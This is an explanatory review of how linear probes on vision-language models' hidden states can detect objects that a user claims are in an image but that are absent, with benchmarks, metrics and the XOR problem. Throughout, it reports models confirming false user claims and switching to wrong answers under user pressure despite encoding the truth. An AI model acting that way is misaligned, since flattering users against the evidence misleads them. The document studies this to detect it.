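# Linear probes for objects that a user claims are in an image but are not: what the hidden states of vision-language models reveal

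## How does a vision-language model handle a claim about an image, and what is a linear probe?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. VLMs sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination. Often the user's text has already mentioned the missing object.

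A user shows a vision-language model a photograph of a living room with a sofa, a bookshelf and no lamp, and asks, "What colour is the lamp beside the sofa?" The model replies that it is white. The lamp is the *claimed object*, the object that the user's text asserts, presupposes or asks about. Because the lamp is absent and the answer affirms it, the case is a *false confirmation*. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model is asked about the colour of the ball in a picture of a surfing dog and describes a green ball, although the picture contains no ball.

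When a model agrees that a room contains a lamp that isn't there, its answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have processed the picture so coarsely that nothing inside it distinguishes a room with a lamp from a room without one. Or its internal activations may have encoded the lamp's absence, but later steps of the computation still produced an answer that matched the user's wording. To investigate, researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. They can then test how accurately the probe detects that the lamp is absent when the model says it is present, and which layers and which words or parts of the image carry the signal. Very few experiments test exactly this case. Most of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as captions that conflict with the picture or yes/no questions about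 objects, and from open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### From image to answer

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and an alignment network that connects the two. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) describes these parts in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used throughout this literature. The vision encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, the language model is Vicuna-1.5-7B, and a small two-layer network connects them.

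The encoder receives the image at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The alignment network then converts each patch vector into an *image token*, which has the format that the language model uses for words. (Other models use fewer image tokens; InstructBLIP compresses the whole image into 32.) The user's text arrives in the same format, with one vector for each word or piece of a word. The language model receives the image tokens and text tokens as one sequence.

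This sequence passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from the tokens before it, and a further step transforms the result. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is the vector the model holds for that token there. Because attention only reaches backwards, the order of image and text determines which tokens can carry information about both. After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state at the end of the prompt into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring entry normally becomes the first token of the answer. For a yes/no question, this token is effectively the answer. When Jayakumar and Thilak put 9,000 such questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first token was "Yes" 3,893 times and "No" 5,107 times. Models differ in their number of layers, so layers are easier to compare across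 models by *relative depth*, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 14 of 28, for example, has a relative depth of 0.5.

*NVLM* (2024), a report on a family of multimodal models, attributes the popularity of the one-sequence design to its simplicity. LLaVA and InternVL both use this design. In the alternative, cross-attention, the image tokens never enter the text sequence, and extra layers inside the language model attend to them instead. Llama 3-V and one version of NVLM use cross-attention. It saves computation on high-resolution images, which otherwise make the sequence very long, and developers can freeze the language model's own layers to preserve its performance on plain text, but it is harder to implement. Because the language layers of a cross-attention model hold no hidden states for image tokens, a probe has to use the hidden states at text positions or the encoder's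 output.

### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, b is a single number, and w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z = w · h + b to a number p between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the claimed object is absent. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high when the object is absent and low when it is present. It does not change the VLM's own weights.

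Training the probe means searching for one flat boundary between two groups of hidden states. Researchers restrict it to a flat boundary because a large classifier might compute the answer from raw visual detail. A linear probe succeeds on new examples only if the information already lies along a single direction in the hidden states. Researchers commonly fit one probe per layer and compare the results. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which examines how a text-only model misses medical hazards, does this at all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies a linear classifier to LLaVA to estimate which object categories the hidden states mark as present. The classifier's input is one long vector that joins a token's hidden states and its initial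 embedding.

A common metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "absent" and "present", so it suits graded scores such as those from the linear hallucination scorer in *CLOSE* (2026).

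Balanced accuracy does depend on that line. It is the average of the probe's accuracy on absent objects and its accuracy on present objects. If nine in ten claims in a test set are true, a probe that always outputs "present" reaches 90% ordinary accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output layer, as if that state were the last one, to get a ranking of words at that depth. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) uses it to look for the right answer in the middle layers when the final answer is wrong. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) explains that if the lens recovers correct answers at some layer, a probe there will do well too, but a probe can also find information that the lens misses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers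 with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens systematically favours some vocabulary items, and that in some models its top word is often the input word in more than half the layers. Failing to find information with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

### The forms a false claim takes

Zhang and colleagues classify conflicts between text and image by what the text gets wrong. Let Obj(V) be the set of objects in the image and Obj(T) the set of objects the text mentions.

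- An object conflict occurs when Obj(T) ⊈ Obj(V): the text mentions a cat and the image contains only a dog.
- In an attribute conflict, every object in the text is in the image, Obj(T) ⊆ Obj(V), but the attributes differ. The text describes a red apple and the apple in the image is green.
- In a relationship conflict the objects again match and the relations between them differ, as when the text puts the cat on the table and the image shows it on the floor.

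The lamp example is an object conflict, but object and attribute conflicts are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions with false premises, lists "What color is the man's hat?" under false *attributes*. The man in the image is bareheaded, so by the set definition the hat is a missing object.

Prompts also differ in how they mention an object. "Is there a lamp?" leaves both answers open, "What colour is the lamp?" presupposes the lamp, and "There is a lamp beside the sofa" asserts it. A caption or report supplied with the picture can also mention the lamp without the user personally vouching for it. A text can also name an object without claiming that it is present. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) separates objects that a text names only as the purpose of something else, as the target of a search, as a mere possibility, as the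 content of a sign or picture, or as a general kind. A model that writes "possibly a lamp" has not confirmed a lamp, so a study that counts every use of the word will overstate the number of false confirmations.

### Yes/no questions and the POPE benchmark

For yes/no questions, the reference point since 2023 has been POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced. "Probing" here just means asking; no classifier reads the hidden states. The original test used 500 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and put six questions of the type "Is there a chair in the image?" to the model about each. Half the questions concern objects that are present. The benchmark picks the absent ones in three ways:

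- random: any objects that the image lacks;
- popular: the most frequent objects in the whole dataset that the image lacks;
- adversarial: absent objects that most often appear together with the things the image does show, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

Accuracy fell from random to popular to adversarial objects. InstructBLIP, the best of the early models, scored 88.7%, 81.4% and 74.4% respectively. Because half of the correct answers were "no", MultiModal-GPT scored exactly 50% on the popular and adversarial questions by answering "yes" to all of them.

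POPE's clean labels suit probing, but it produces few false confirmations, which are the cases that matter here. In their rerun, Jayakumar and Thilak found that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "Yes" for 182 of the 1,500 absent objects in the adversarial set, 112 in the popular set and 43 in the random set. A probe that merely reproduced the model's answers would have a *pooled accuracy* of 83% over all 3,000 adversarial questions, but 0% on the 182 false confirmations. *Accuracy on false confirmations* therefore needs to be reported separately, because a probe can have a high pooled score and still fail completely in the lamp case.

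False confirmations are easy to miscount because LLaVA's vocabulary contains several versions of "yes" and "no", with and without a leading space. An evaluation script that compares two versions the model never produces counts 660 correct rejections in the adversarial set as confirmations, giving a total of 842 false confirmations instead of 182.

### How often models accept a false claim

Models do much worse when a question presupposes an absent object than when it asks about the object directly. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question on the same images in *PVFH-Bench*. For each of 258 COCO images, they selected one visible object and one absent look-alike, such as a visible newspaper and an absent magazine. They tested ten models, five of them also in a reasoning mode, and used another language model to grade the answers.

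| Type of question | Claimed object | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Present (newspaper) | 97.4% |
| Yes/no | Absent look-alike (magazine) | 77.8% |
| Presupposes the object | Absent, chosen at random | 72.8% |
| Presupposes the object | Absent look-alike (magazine) | 43.5% |

The second and fourth rows concern the same absent object in the same image, but changing the question lowers accuracy by 34 points. This behaviour is nearly the same as in the lamp case. In the hardest setting, accuracy ranges from 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B. Reasoning before answering lowered average accuracy in that setting from 60.9% to 40.2% across the five models that can answer with or without reasoning. The earlier dataset by Zhang and colleagues, which mixes object, attribute and relationship conflicts, gave similar results. Every model they tested hallucinated in more than 40%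 of its answers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did so in 84% or 93%, depending on which model judged the output. Object conflicts were the easiest type.

Larger commercial models make related errors. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edits an essential part out of a picture and asks about that part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly reported the part as not visible 44.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 75.4%, although both recognised the objects in the unedited images more than 94% of the time. Models from the same family can also differ on a single item. In an example from *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the text suggests a mouse that is not in the picture, and Gemini-3-Flash confirms it while Gemini-3-Pro does not.

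A user's flat assertion can also change a model's answer, at least on other tasks. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) repeated questions that a model had answered correctly, this time adding a wrong answer from the user. The questions covered clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. On average, models switched to the wrong answer in 57.9% of cases when the user simply stated it, compared with 45.1% for appeals to authority and 39.8% for appeals to what other people think. In MM-SY, a benchmark from *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the user contradicts a correct answer in a second turn. On questions about object presence, LLaVA-1.5 gave in to the user in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the user's tone, and GPT-4V in 31% to 61%. These models date from 2023 and 2024. The user's claim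 can also be the reverse of the one in the lamp case, as in the benchmark's lead example, where the user denies that there are people in a picture that plainly shows them.

Supplied text has a less consistent effect, and a score from one set of captions does not carry over to another. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired pictures of odd scenes with false sentences describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% from the image alone and 7.9% with the false text, despite a prompt to prioritize the picture. But it scored 68.0% on a subset of 100 images when a different language model had written the false sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved with false text under that prompt, from 8.6% to 52.3%.

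None of these figures separates a model that cannot make out the picture from one that can but goes along with the user anyway. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, though they tested counts instead of absent objects. They kept only images on which a model had counted correctly when asked directly, then asked it to describe too many objects, such as four waterlilies where there were three. With two to four objects in the picture, the three 7-billion-parameter models went along with the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. Above four objects, the rate approached 80% to 90%, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less certain of their original count in the larger groups, so some of this may be weak perception. Still, whenever a model accepted a false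 number, it had already given the right one for the same image. Only an examination of the hidden states can show whether the right number was still present in them during the misleading run.

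## How is a probe for a claimed but absent object built and scored?

To train a probe for a missing lamp, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the lamp is there. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, built such a set for a nearly identical case. Their questions presuppose an object by asking for its colour, number, location or state, but half of the images lack that object. They tested two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small sub-networks. Their main probe takes the router's probabilities as input, but they also trained probes on Qwen's hidden states with the same examples and procedure.

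### Building the probe

Building a probe starts with pairs of images and claims about them. In Guo and colleagues' main dataset, each pair consists of a photograph that contains an object and a copy from which image-editing software has removed it. Both versions come with a question about that object, so a probe can't predict the right label from the object's name. The edit has to remove every object of that category. If the claim is about a lamp, for example, any lamp left in the image would make it true. An automatic check passed 31,222 pairs, and a researcher inspected 235 pairs by eye, including some from a second dataset.

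Researchers can also write false claims about unedited photographs. Wang and colleagues fill in templates that ask, for instance, whether the absent object is to the left or right of a visible one, or larger or smaller than it. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, pair a labeled image with a caption containing a different label chosen at random. Choosing labels at random is easy, but many of the mismatches are obvious, such as a horse caption on a picture of a car.

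Next, the researchers pass each image and prompt through the frozen model and store the hidden states at every layer they want to test. They also choose a position in the text. Guo and colleagues use the tokens of the object's name in the question and average them if the name has several. The image comes before the question, so the hidden states at the name can combine the word with the picture. *CLOSE* instead uses the first token of an object's name in the model's own caption. To learn what the model encodes before it answers, researchers must use a position before the answer begins, because a later hidden state may simply encode words from the answer, such as "the lamp is white".

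The researchers then standardise each entry of the hidden state, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples alone. With y = 1 for an absent object and y = 0 for a present one, regularised logistic regression looks for the weights w and the number b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The first part of the loss is large when the probe assigns a low probability p to the correct label. The second part, the regularisation, is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, and it keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe easily memorises its training data, because hidden states have thousands of entries. When there are more entries than training examples, a flat boundary can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones. In Marks's 2024 forum post *What's up with LLMs representing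 XORs of arbitrary features?*, for example, the hidden states had 5,120 entries and the training set held only 2,400 statements. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), which tested text-only models, making the regularisation a thousand times stronger raised the mean AUROC of the best-layer probes from 0.935 to 0.957.

The layer, the penalty and the threshold for "absent" must be chosen on a development set, a portion of the data used for neither training nor the final test. Trying 48 layers on the test set and reporting the best one will overstate the result, since some of the differences between layers are luck. Guo and colleagues used 20,000 pairs for training, 5,446 for development and 5,776 for testing, and kept all images of one scene in the same portion. They chose the penalty by AUROC and the threshold by balanced accuracy, then kept both fixed. With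 less data, researchers can use cross-validation, which splits the training set into parts and holds out each in turn. Lee and colleagues picked the five best layers this way and averaged their probes, which gave an AUROC of 0.954. The best single layer, chosen with hindsight, gave 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and the last layer 0.918.

The final test uses images, and ideally objects, that were not used to build the probe. A probe trained on lamps and magazines may have learned a separate cue for the absence of each, and neither cue would help with a missing dog. Testing on a second dataset is harder still. The AUROC of Guo and colleagues' router probe for Qwen fell from 0.9988 on new scenes to 0.8095 on the second dataset. The original threshold transferred even less well than the ranking, and the probe flagged 79 of 115 images as lacking an object that they contained.

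Two checks catch mistakes in the procedure. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the training and development labels 20 times and retrained the Gemma probe, its mean AUROC against the true labels was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Scores far below 50% are also a warning. Some of Marks's probes produced them, and people discussing his post traced them to how a small, balanced dataset was split. If statements that mention India happen to be mostly true in the training portion, they must be mostly false in the remainder.

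### Absence, conflict and agreement are different targets

The same recipe can produce three quite different probes, depending on what the labels describe. A probe can detect a fact about the image (there is no lamp), a conflict between the image and the text (the user claims an object that is absent) or the model's behaviour (it is about to agree). A few cases show how the labels come apart:

| Claimed object | Image shows | Model's answer | Lamp absent? | Conflict? | Agreement? |
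|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Sofa only | Affirms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp | Sofa only | Rejects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lamp | Lamp and sofa | Affirms | No | No | Yes |
| Sofa | Sofa only | Affirms | Yes | No | Yes |

The first row is a false confirmation. If every user in the dataset says there is a lamp, the last row disappears, and the labels for a missing lamp and for a conflict become identical. A probe that only detects lamps in pictures would then score well as a conflict detector.

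Hua and colleagues trained separate probes for what the image shows, what the caption names and whether the two agree. They used conflicting image and caption pairs for the first two probes, and added consistent pairs for the third. On Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, the image and caption probes were both highly accurate after the early layers, whichever of the two the prompt asked about. The agreement probe approached an accuracy of 1.0 only in the last layers, and always peaked later than the others. A probe can therefore read what the image shows from layers where the mismatch is not yet fully readable. Unlike in the lamp case, the false text here is a caption and not the user's own claim. The accuracies are also pooled over all test pairs, whether or not the false text misled the model.

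The clearest example of a probe for behaviour comes from language models without image input. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions, then challenged their answers with user messages such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They labelled an example positive if the model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and negative if it kept the correct answer. Gemma-3-4B switched in 40.7% of the cases where its first answer was correct. A linear probe on its hidden states at layer 15 distinguished the two outcomes with 99.6% accuracy.

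That probe detects capitulation, but its accuracy does not show that the model still encodes the right answer when it gives in. For each attention head (one of the parallel units through which a layer moves information between tokens), Genadi and colleagues compared the probe's direction with a direction for truthful answers from earlier work. The mean cosine similarity was −0.22, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If giving in were the reverse of truthfulness, the value should have been close to −1. Similarly, a probe could predict perfectly that a vision-language model will agree about the lamp without containing any information about whether the lamp is there.

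### Why a conflict is hard for a linear classifier

The conflict is the hardest of these targets, and an example with two objects shows why. Let c = 0 if the user claims a lamp and c = 1 if the user claims a sofa. Let s = 0 if the image shows only a lamp and s = 1 if it shows only a sofa. The claim is false whenever c and s differ. This is an *exclusive-or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two values is 1.

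Suppose the hidden state contained only c and s, as two separate features. A linear probe would compute ac + es + b, with weights a and e, and would have to produce a positive number for a mismatch and a negative one for a match:

- lamp claimed, lamp shown: b < 0
- sofa claimed, sofa shown: a + e + b < 0
- sofa claimed, lamp shown: a + b > 0
- lamp claimed, sofa shown: e + b > 0

Adding the first two lines gives a + e + 2b < 0, and adding the last two gives a + e + 2b > 0. These inequalities cannot both hold, so no such probe exists. If a linear probe does detect the mismatch in a real model, the model's nonlinear layers must already have combined the claim with the picture.

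A probe can reach 75% accuracy on a balanced test of this kind without any combination, because a flat boundary can get three of the four cases right, though not all four. AUROC is a stricter measure here because, if the four cases are equally common, every probe of the form ac + es + b has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

The argument also depends on crossing the objects and the images. Suppose a dataset mentions only lamps and compares "lamp claimed and absent" with everything else, including prompts that claim nothing. The target is then a logical AND, so a linear probe can add one point for "lamp claimed" and one for "lamp absent" and flag any total above 1.5. It would be perfectly accurate even if the model had never compared the claim with the image.

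A successful XOR probe shows that the model combined the two pieces of information, but the combination may be a by-product. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements with and without the word "not", and found that a linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of the name and the negation, for which the model has no obvious use. One commenter tried to reproduce the effect with another model and product reviews, but the probe reached only 75% accuracy, no better than a plain *or* can achieve. Another commenter suggested that the model may encode each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, which would be enough for a probe to read the XOR if the difference is systematic. In the same way, a probe might be able to read a mismatch between claim and image even if no part of the model checks for one.

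Regularisation affects which of these signals a probe finds. *Compressed Computation* (2025) calculates readout weights for a small artificial network, and the largest is 4 for a single feature and about 13 for an XOR. Since the penalty grows with the square of the weights, a regularised probe will tend to use the single feature when the training data allow either. In the lamp case, a badly balanced dataset therefore pushes the probe towards the claim alone or the image alone, even if the conflict is readable.

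### Scoring the false confirmations

Suppose a test set has 1,000 false claims and 1,000 true ones. The model affirms 300 of the false claims and rejects the other 700. A probe flags 150 of the 300 and 630 of the 700 as "object absent", and it wrongly flags 100 of the true claims. Its pooled accuracy is (150 + 630 + 900) / 2,000, or 84%, but it detects only half of the false claims that the model affirmed. The pooled accuracy is high because the probe does well on claims that the model already judged correctly.

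To compare this with a probe that merely copies the model's answer, assume that the model affirms 900 of the true claims and denies 100:

| Case | Number | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by a copy of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, model affirms | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| False claim, model rejects | 700 | 630 | 700 |
| True claim, model affirms | 900 | 40 | 0 |
| True claim, model denies | 100 | 60 | 100 |
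| Pooled accuracy | 2,000 | 84% | 80% |

The copy misses every false confirmation, while the other probe detects half of them, yet their pooled accuracies differ by only four points. The rarer false confirmations are, the less pooled accuracy depends on detecting them. On the adversarial POPE questions, a probe could miss all 182 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's false confirmations and still have 93.9% accuracy if it got everything else right.

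Accuracy on false confirmations needs a comparison group, since a probe that flags every claim would score 100%. The right group is the true claims that the model also affirmed, shown in the third row of the table. The model answers yes in both groups, so a probe that only copied the answer would have an AUROC of 0.5. The example probe flags 50% of the affirmed false claims and 4% of the affirmed true ones, so it carries some information beyond the answer. Correctly rejected false claims would be the wrong comparison group, because the object is absent there too and only the model's behaviour differs.

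*CLOSE* makes this comparison for objects that models name in their own captions, and also asks each model whether the object it named is really there. Across eight development groups, the hidden-state scorer placed 68% to 82% of the hallucinated objects that the model confidently confirmed among the riskiest 35% of all mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model also affirmed. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *CLOSE* also compares hallucinated and real objects within groups of mentions to which the model gave a similar probability of "yes". In these groups, that probability alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77, and adding the hidden states raised this to 0.65 to 0.86. The hidden states thus hold information that the answer lacks, although the false claims here came from the model and not from a user.

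Many studies split their results by the true answer to each question, which is less useful. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025), which trains a detector for words with no counterpart in the image, reports accuracy separately for questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no. This exposes a method that always answers yes, but the second group mixes false claims the model rejected with those it affirmed. In the worked example, the probe would score 78% on that group, a weighted average of its 90% and 50% scores on the two kinds of claim.

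### Deciding what counts as a confirmation

All of this assumes that researchers know which claims the model affirmed. The evaluation script in Jayakumar and Thilak's audit of POPE gets many of them wrong. It compares only two of the eight entries for "yes" and "no" in LLaVA-1.5-7B's vocabulary, and the model never produces either of those two.

On the adversarial questions, this comparison turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". The share of "yes" answers rose from 45.2% to 76.0%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for "yes", fell from 0.8221 to 0.7608. The error distorts a probing study more than this six-point drop suggests. Of the 842 apparent false confirmations, 660 were actually correct rejections. A probe that copies the model's real answer would flag those 660 and so appear to detect 78% of false confirmations, although it detects none of the real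 ones. On the random questions, where real false confirmations are rarest, the same probe would appear to detect 91%.

Four further models had related problems. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, the two-entry comparison gave the F1 score of a model that always answers yes, while a list of all eight LLaVA-1.5 entries gave an F1 of zero, the score of a model that never does. The same answers would therefore yield 1,500 false confirmations or none, depending on the method. Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" worked for most models but failed on InstructBLIP, where the decoded text did not start with the answer. Looking up the entries in each model's own vocabulary worked for every model. Jayakumar and Thilak also recommend recording the first generated token for every question and publishing the records. Their audit does not prove any published result wrong, because none of the six papers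 they surveyed describes its method for reading the answers, and their own main run used a compressed version of LLaVA, which may behave slightly differently.

Questions that presuppose an object can't be scored by checking for a "yes" token, so someone has to judge the whole answer. Under Wang and colleagues' grading rule, an answer is correct if it says the object is not visible, rejects the premise, or declines the comparison for that reason. It is wrong if it locates the absent object or is a bare "yes" or "no". But a bare "No" to "Is the magazine to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" may be a clumsy way of rejecting the premise, so a probing study would do better to set such answers aside than to count them as false confirmations.

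When answers are sampled at random, the same hidden state can belong to both the group where the model affirms the object and the group where it denies it. Guo and colleagues sampled five answers for each image and question. The hidden states of the prompt are the same for all five, but the answers may differ. Always taking the highest-scoring next token, as Genadi and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

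### How simple the probe can be

Lee and colleagues tested whether a probe simpler than the usual linear one could detect hallucinated text. They gave three text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of factual and hallucinated text from three datasets and stored the hidden state at the last token. They then subtracted the mean hidden state for factual text, μ₀, from the mean for hallucinated text, μ₁, and scored new examples only by how far they lay along the difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. This single direction reached an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for regularised logistic regression on the full hidden state. It achieved about three quarters of logistic regression's margin above chance, although it accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states.

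When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the hidden states, the AUROC of a linear probe dropped to 0.499. This result is close to a mathematical certainty, although they take it as proof that the direction is necessary. Once the two groups have the same mean, every linear score also has the same mean in both, which leaves logistic regression no signal to separate them. The gap between δ's score of 0.834 and the full probe's 0.952 is more informative, as is the failure of complex methods to do better. None of twelve alternative designs beat regularised logistic regression, and a small neural network scored within 0.002 of it in either direction. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the gap between δ and the full probe to correlations among the entries of the hidden state, which a linear probe can correct for if its penalty is strong enough.

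This suggests that a study of absent objects should begin with a mean difference and a regularised linear probe, and use a larger probe only if it performs clearly better. The mean difference also helps check for the XOR problem. In the example with lamps and sofas, matched and mismatched cases have exactly the same mean as long as the claim and the image remain separate features. A clear mean difference in a crossed dataset is therefore a sign that the model has combined them.

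It is unknown how far the result carries over to images, and even directions from different text datasets were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction from the prepared pairs scored an AUROC of only 0.477 on text the model had generated itself. A probe trained on supplied captions may therefore fail on a model's own answers, so researchers have to test it on those answers directly.

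## Can a linear probe tell absent from present objects at all?

A linear probe can tell absent from present objects when the pictures are clear and the objects are common. Averaged over all test cases, linear probes often reach more than 95% accuracy, both at detecting an object in a picture and at detecting a mismatch between a picture and a text. They are less accurate when the object is small, or when the picture contains everything the text mentions but in a different combination.

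### Pictures with false captions

The broadest evidence comes from Hua and colleagues, who tested four 7-billion-parameter models (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision) on five image datasets. Pascal VOC, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100 each have between 10 and 100 object classes, and CUB-Color contains bird photographs labelled with one of 15 colours. Each prompt consisted of an image, a caption naming the wrong class, a question about either the image or the caption, and five possible answers, including the class in the image and the class in the caption.

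The false captions made nearly every model less accurate on every dataset, and most of the wrong answers named the class from the other source. Answering a question about the image with the caption's class is close to confirming a user's false claim, although here the claim comes from a caption and the model chooses from a list. How often models make this error varies widely. Qwen2.5-VL named the right class for the image in 91.7% of cases on Pascal VOC but 34.5% on CIFAR-10. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to make the opposite mistake, answering with the image's class when the question was about the caption.

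The agreement probe's accuracy varied much less. In the last layers it was close to 1.0 on every dataset except CUB-Color. This probe peaks later than the probes for the image and the caption, which makes sense if a model has to encode both classes before it can compare them.

Most of the conflicts are easy because the false class is random. Pascal VOC has 20 classes, so the false caption for a picture of a dog is "cat" only one time in 19. CUB-Color is the only dataset in which the true and false captions always describe similar things (both give the colour of a bird), and the only one on which the agreement probe fell short. A probe with a near-perfect score on Pascal VOC may therefore do worse when a user claims there is a magazine in a picture of a newspaper.

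Hua and colleagues also tested whether the agreement probe had merely memorised combinations of classes. They divided the classes into three groups, trained the probe on pairs from two of them and tested it on pairs from the third. In the middle layers, accuracy on the new classes matched accuracy on the familiar ones, so the signal there is fairly general. Towards the final layers, accuracy on the new classes fell slightly behind.

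Accuracy was much worse on pairs that combined a familiar class with a new one, and in the early layers it was very low, starting at 0%. Every such pair is a conflict, so 0% means the probe labelled all of them as matching. Hua and colleagues suspect that the cause is a test set made up only of conflicts. But the probe classifies each pair separately, so such a test set can only expose a bias towards "matching", not create one. The low accuracy matters in practice because a probe will often have to classify a familiar kind of picture paired with a claim about an object it was never trained on.

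### Readable information can still be faint

Even when a probe can read both the image class and the caption class from the hidden states, one of them may dominate. To measure this, Hua and colleagues clustered the hidden states with k-means, which groups vectors by overall similarity without using labels. They set the number of clusters equal to the number of classes and compared the clusters with the image labels and with the caption labels. They scored each comparison with the V-measure, which is 1 when the clusters match the labels exactly and close to 0 when the two are unrelated.

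For Qwen2.5-VL and questions about the image, the groups followed the image on some datasets and the caption on others:

| Dataset | Correct answers about the image | V-measure for image minus V-measure for caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 0.567 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% | 0.515 |
| CUB-Color | 59.4% | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | −0.185 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | −0.277 |

Across all combinations of model, dataset and requested source, the gap in the last layer correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.94. Some correlation is expected, because the output layer computes the answer from the last layer's hidden states. The comparison is also between whole datasets, so it doesn't show that the groups predict individual errors. An intervention gives the link between gap and accuracy some further support. When Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one attention head in Qwen2.5-VL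 by ten, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank from −0.185 to −0.016, and correct answers about the image rose from 34.5% to 47.5%. Accuracy on questions about the caption fell from 98.3% to 90.5%, so the head seems to push answers towards the image regardless of the question.

The clustering and probe results are compatible. K-means picks up the largest differences between hidden states, while a trained probe can use a direction that accounts for very little of the variation, like the one Lee and colleagues found in text-only models. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the image's class can be read from the hidden states, but not that it has much influence on the answer.

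### A dog behind a black rectangle

A yes/no question about a missing object is closer to the lamp case than a false caption is, because the user's text names the object. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used such questions in POPEv2, a successor to POPE from some of the same researchers. The researchers took 500 COCO images from the data used to train many VLMs, covered one object in each with a black rectangle, and asked whether that object was in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered yes for 95.4% of the objects in the original images, but it answered yes for 51% of the covered ones too. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2-VL-2B rejected 94.2% of the covered objects, while Qwen2-VL-72B rejected only 64.2%.

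The probing experiment was much narrower, covering only one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one question, "Is there a dog in the image?" Li and colleagues used 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with dogs, to train the probes and select the best versions. They then tested the probes on 177 photographs in which they had covered the dog. Each probe received the average of either all image token vectors or all text token vectors. They placed probes on the output of the vision encoder, on the output of the alignment network, and on layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model.

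Within the language model, the accuracy of probes on the image tokens fell with depth from 100% to 94.92% (168 of 177 images). Probes on the text tokens improved after the first layer and did better than the image-token probes in the deeper layers. The model's own preference for "yes" or "no" was correct for only 80.79% of the images (143 of 177). It favored "yes" for the other 34, where the dog was no longer visible, while the image-token probe missed nine at its worst.

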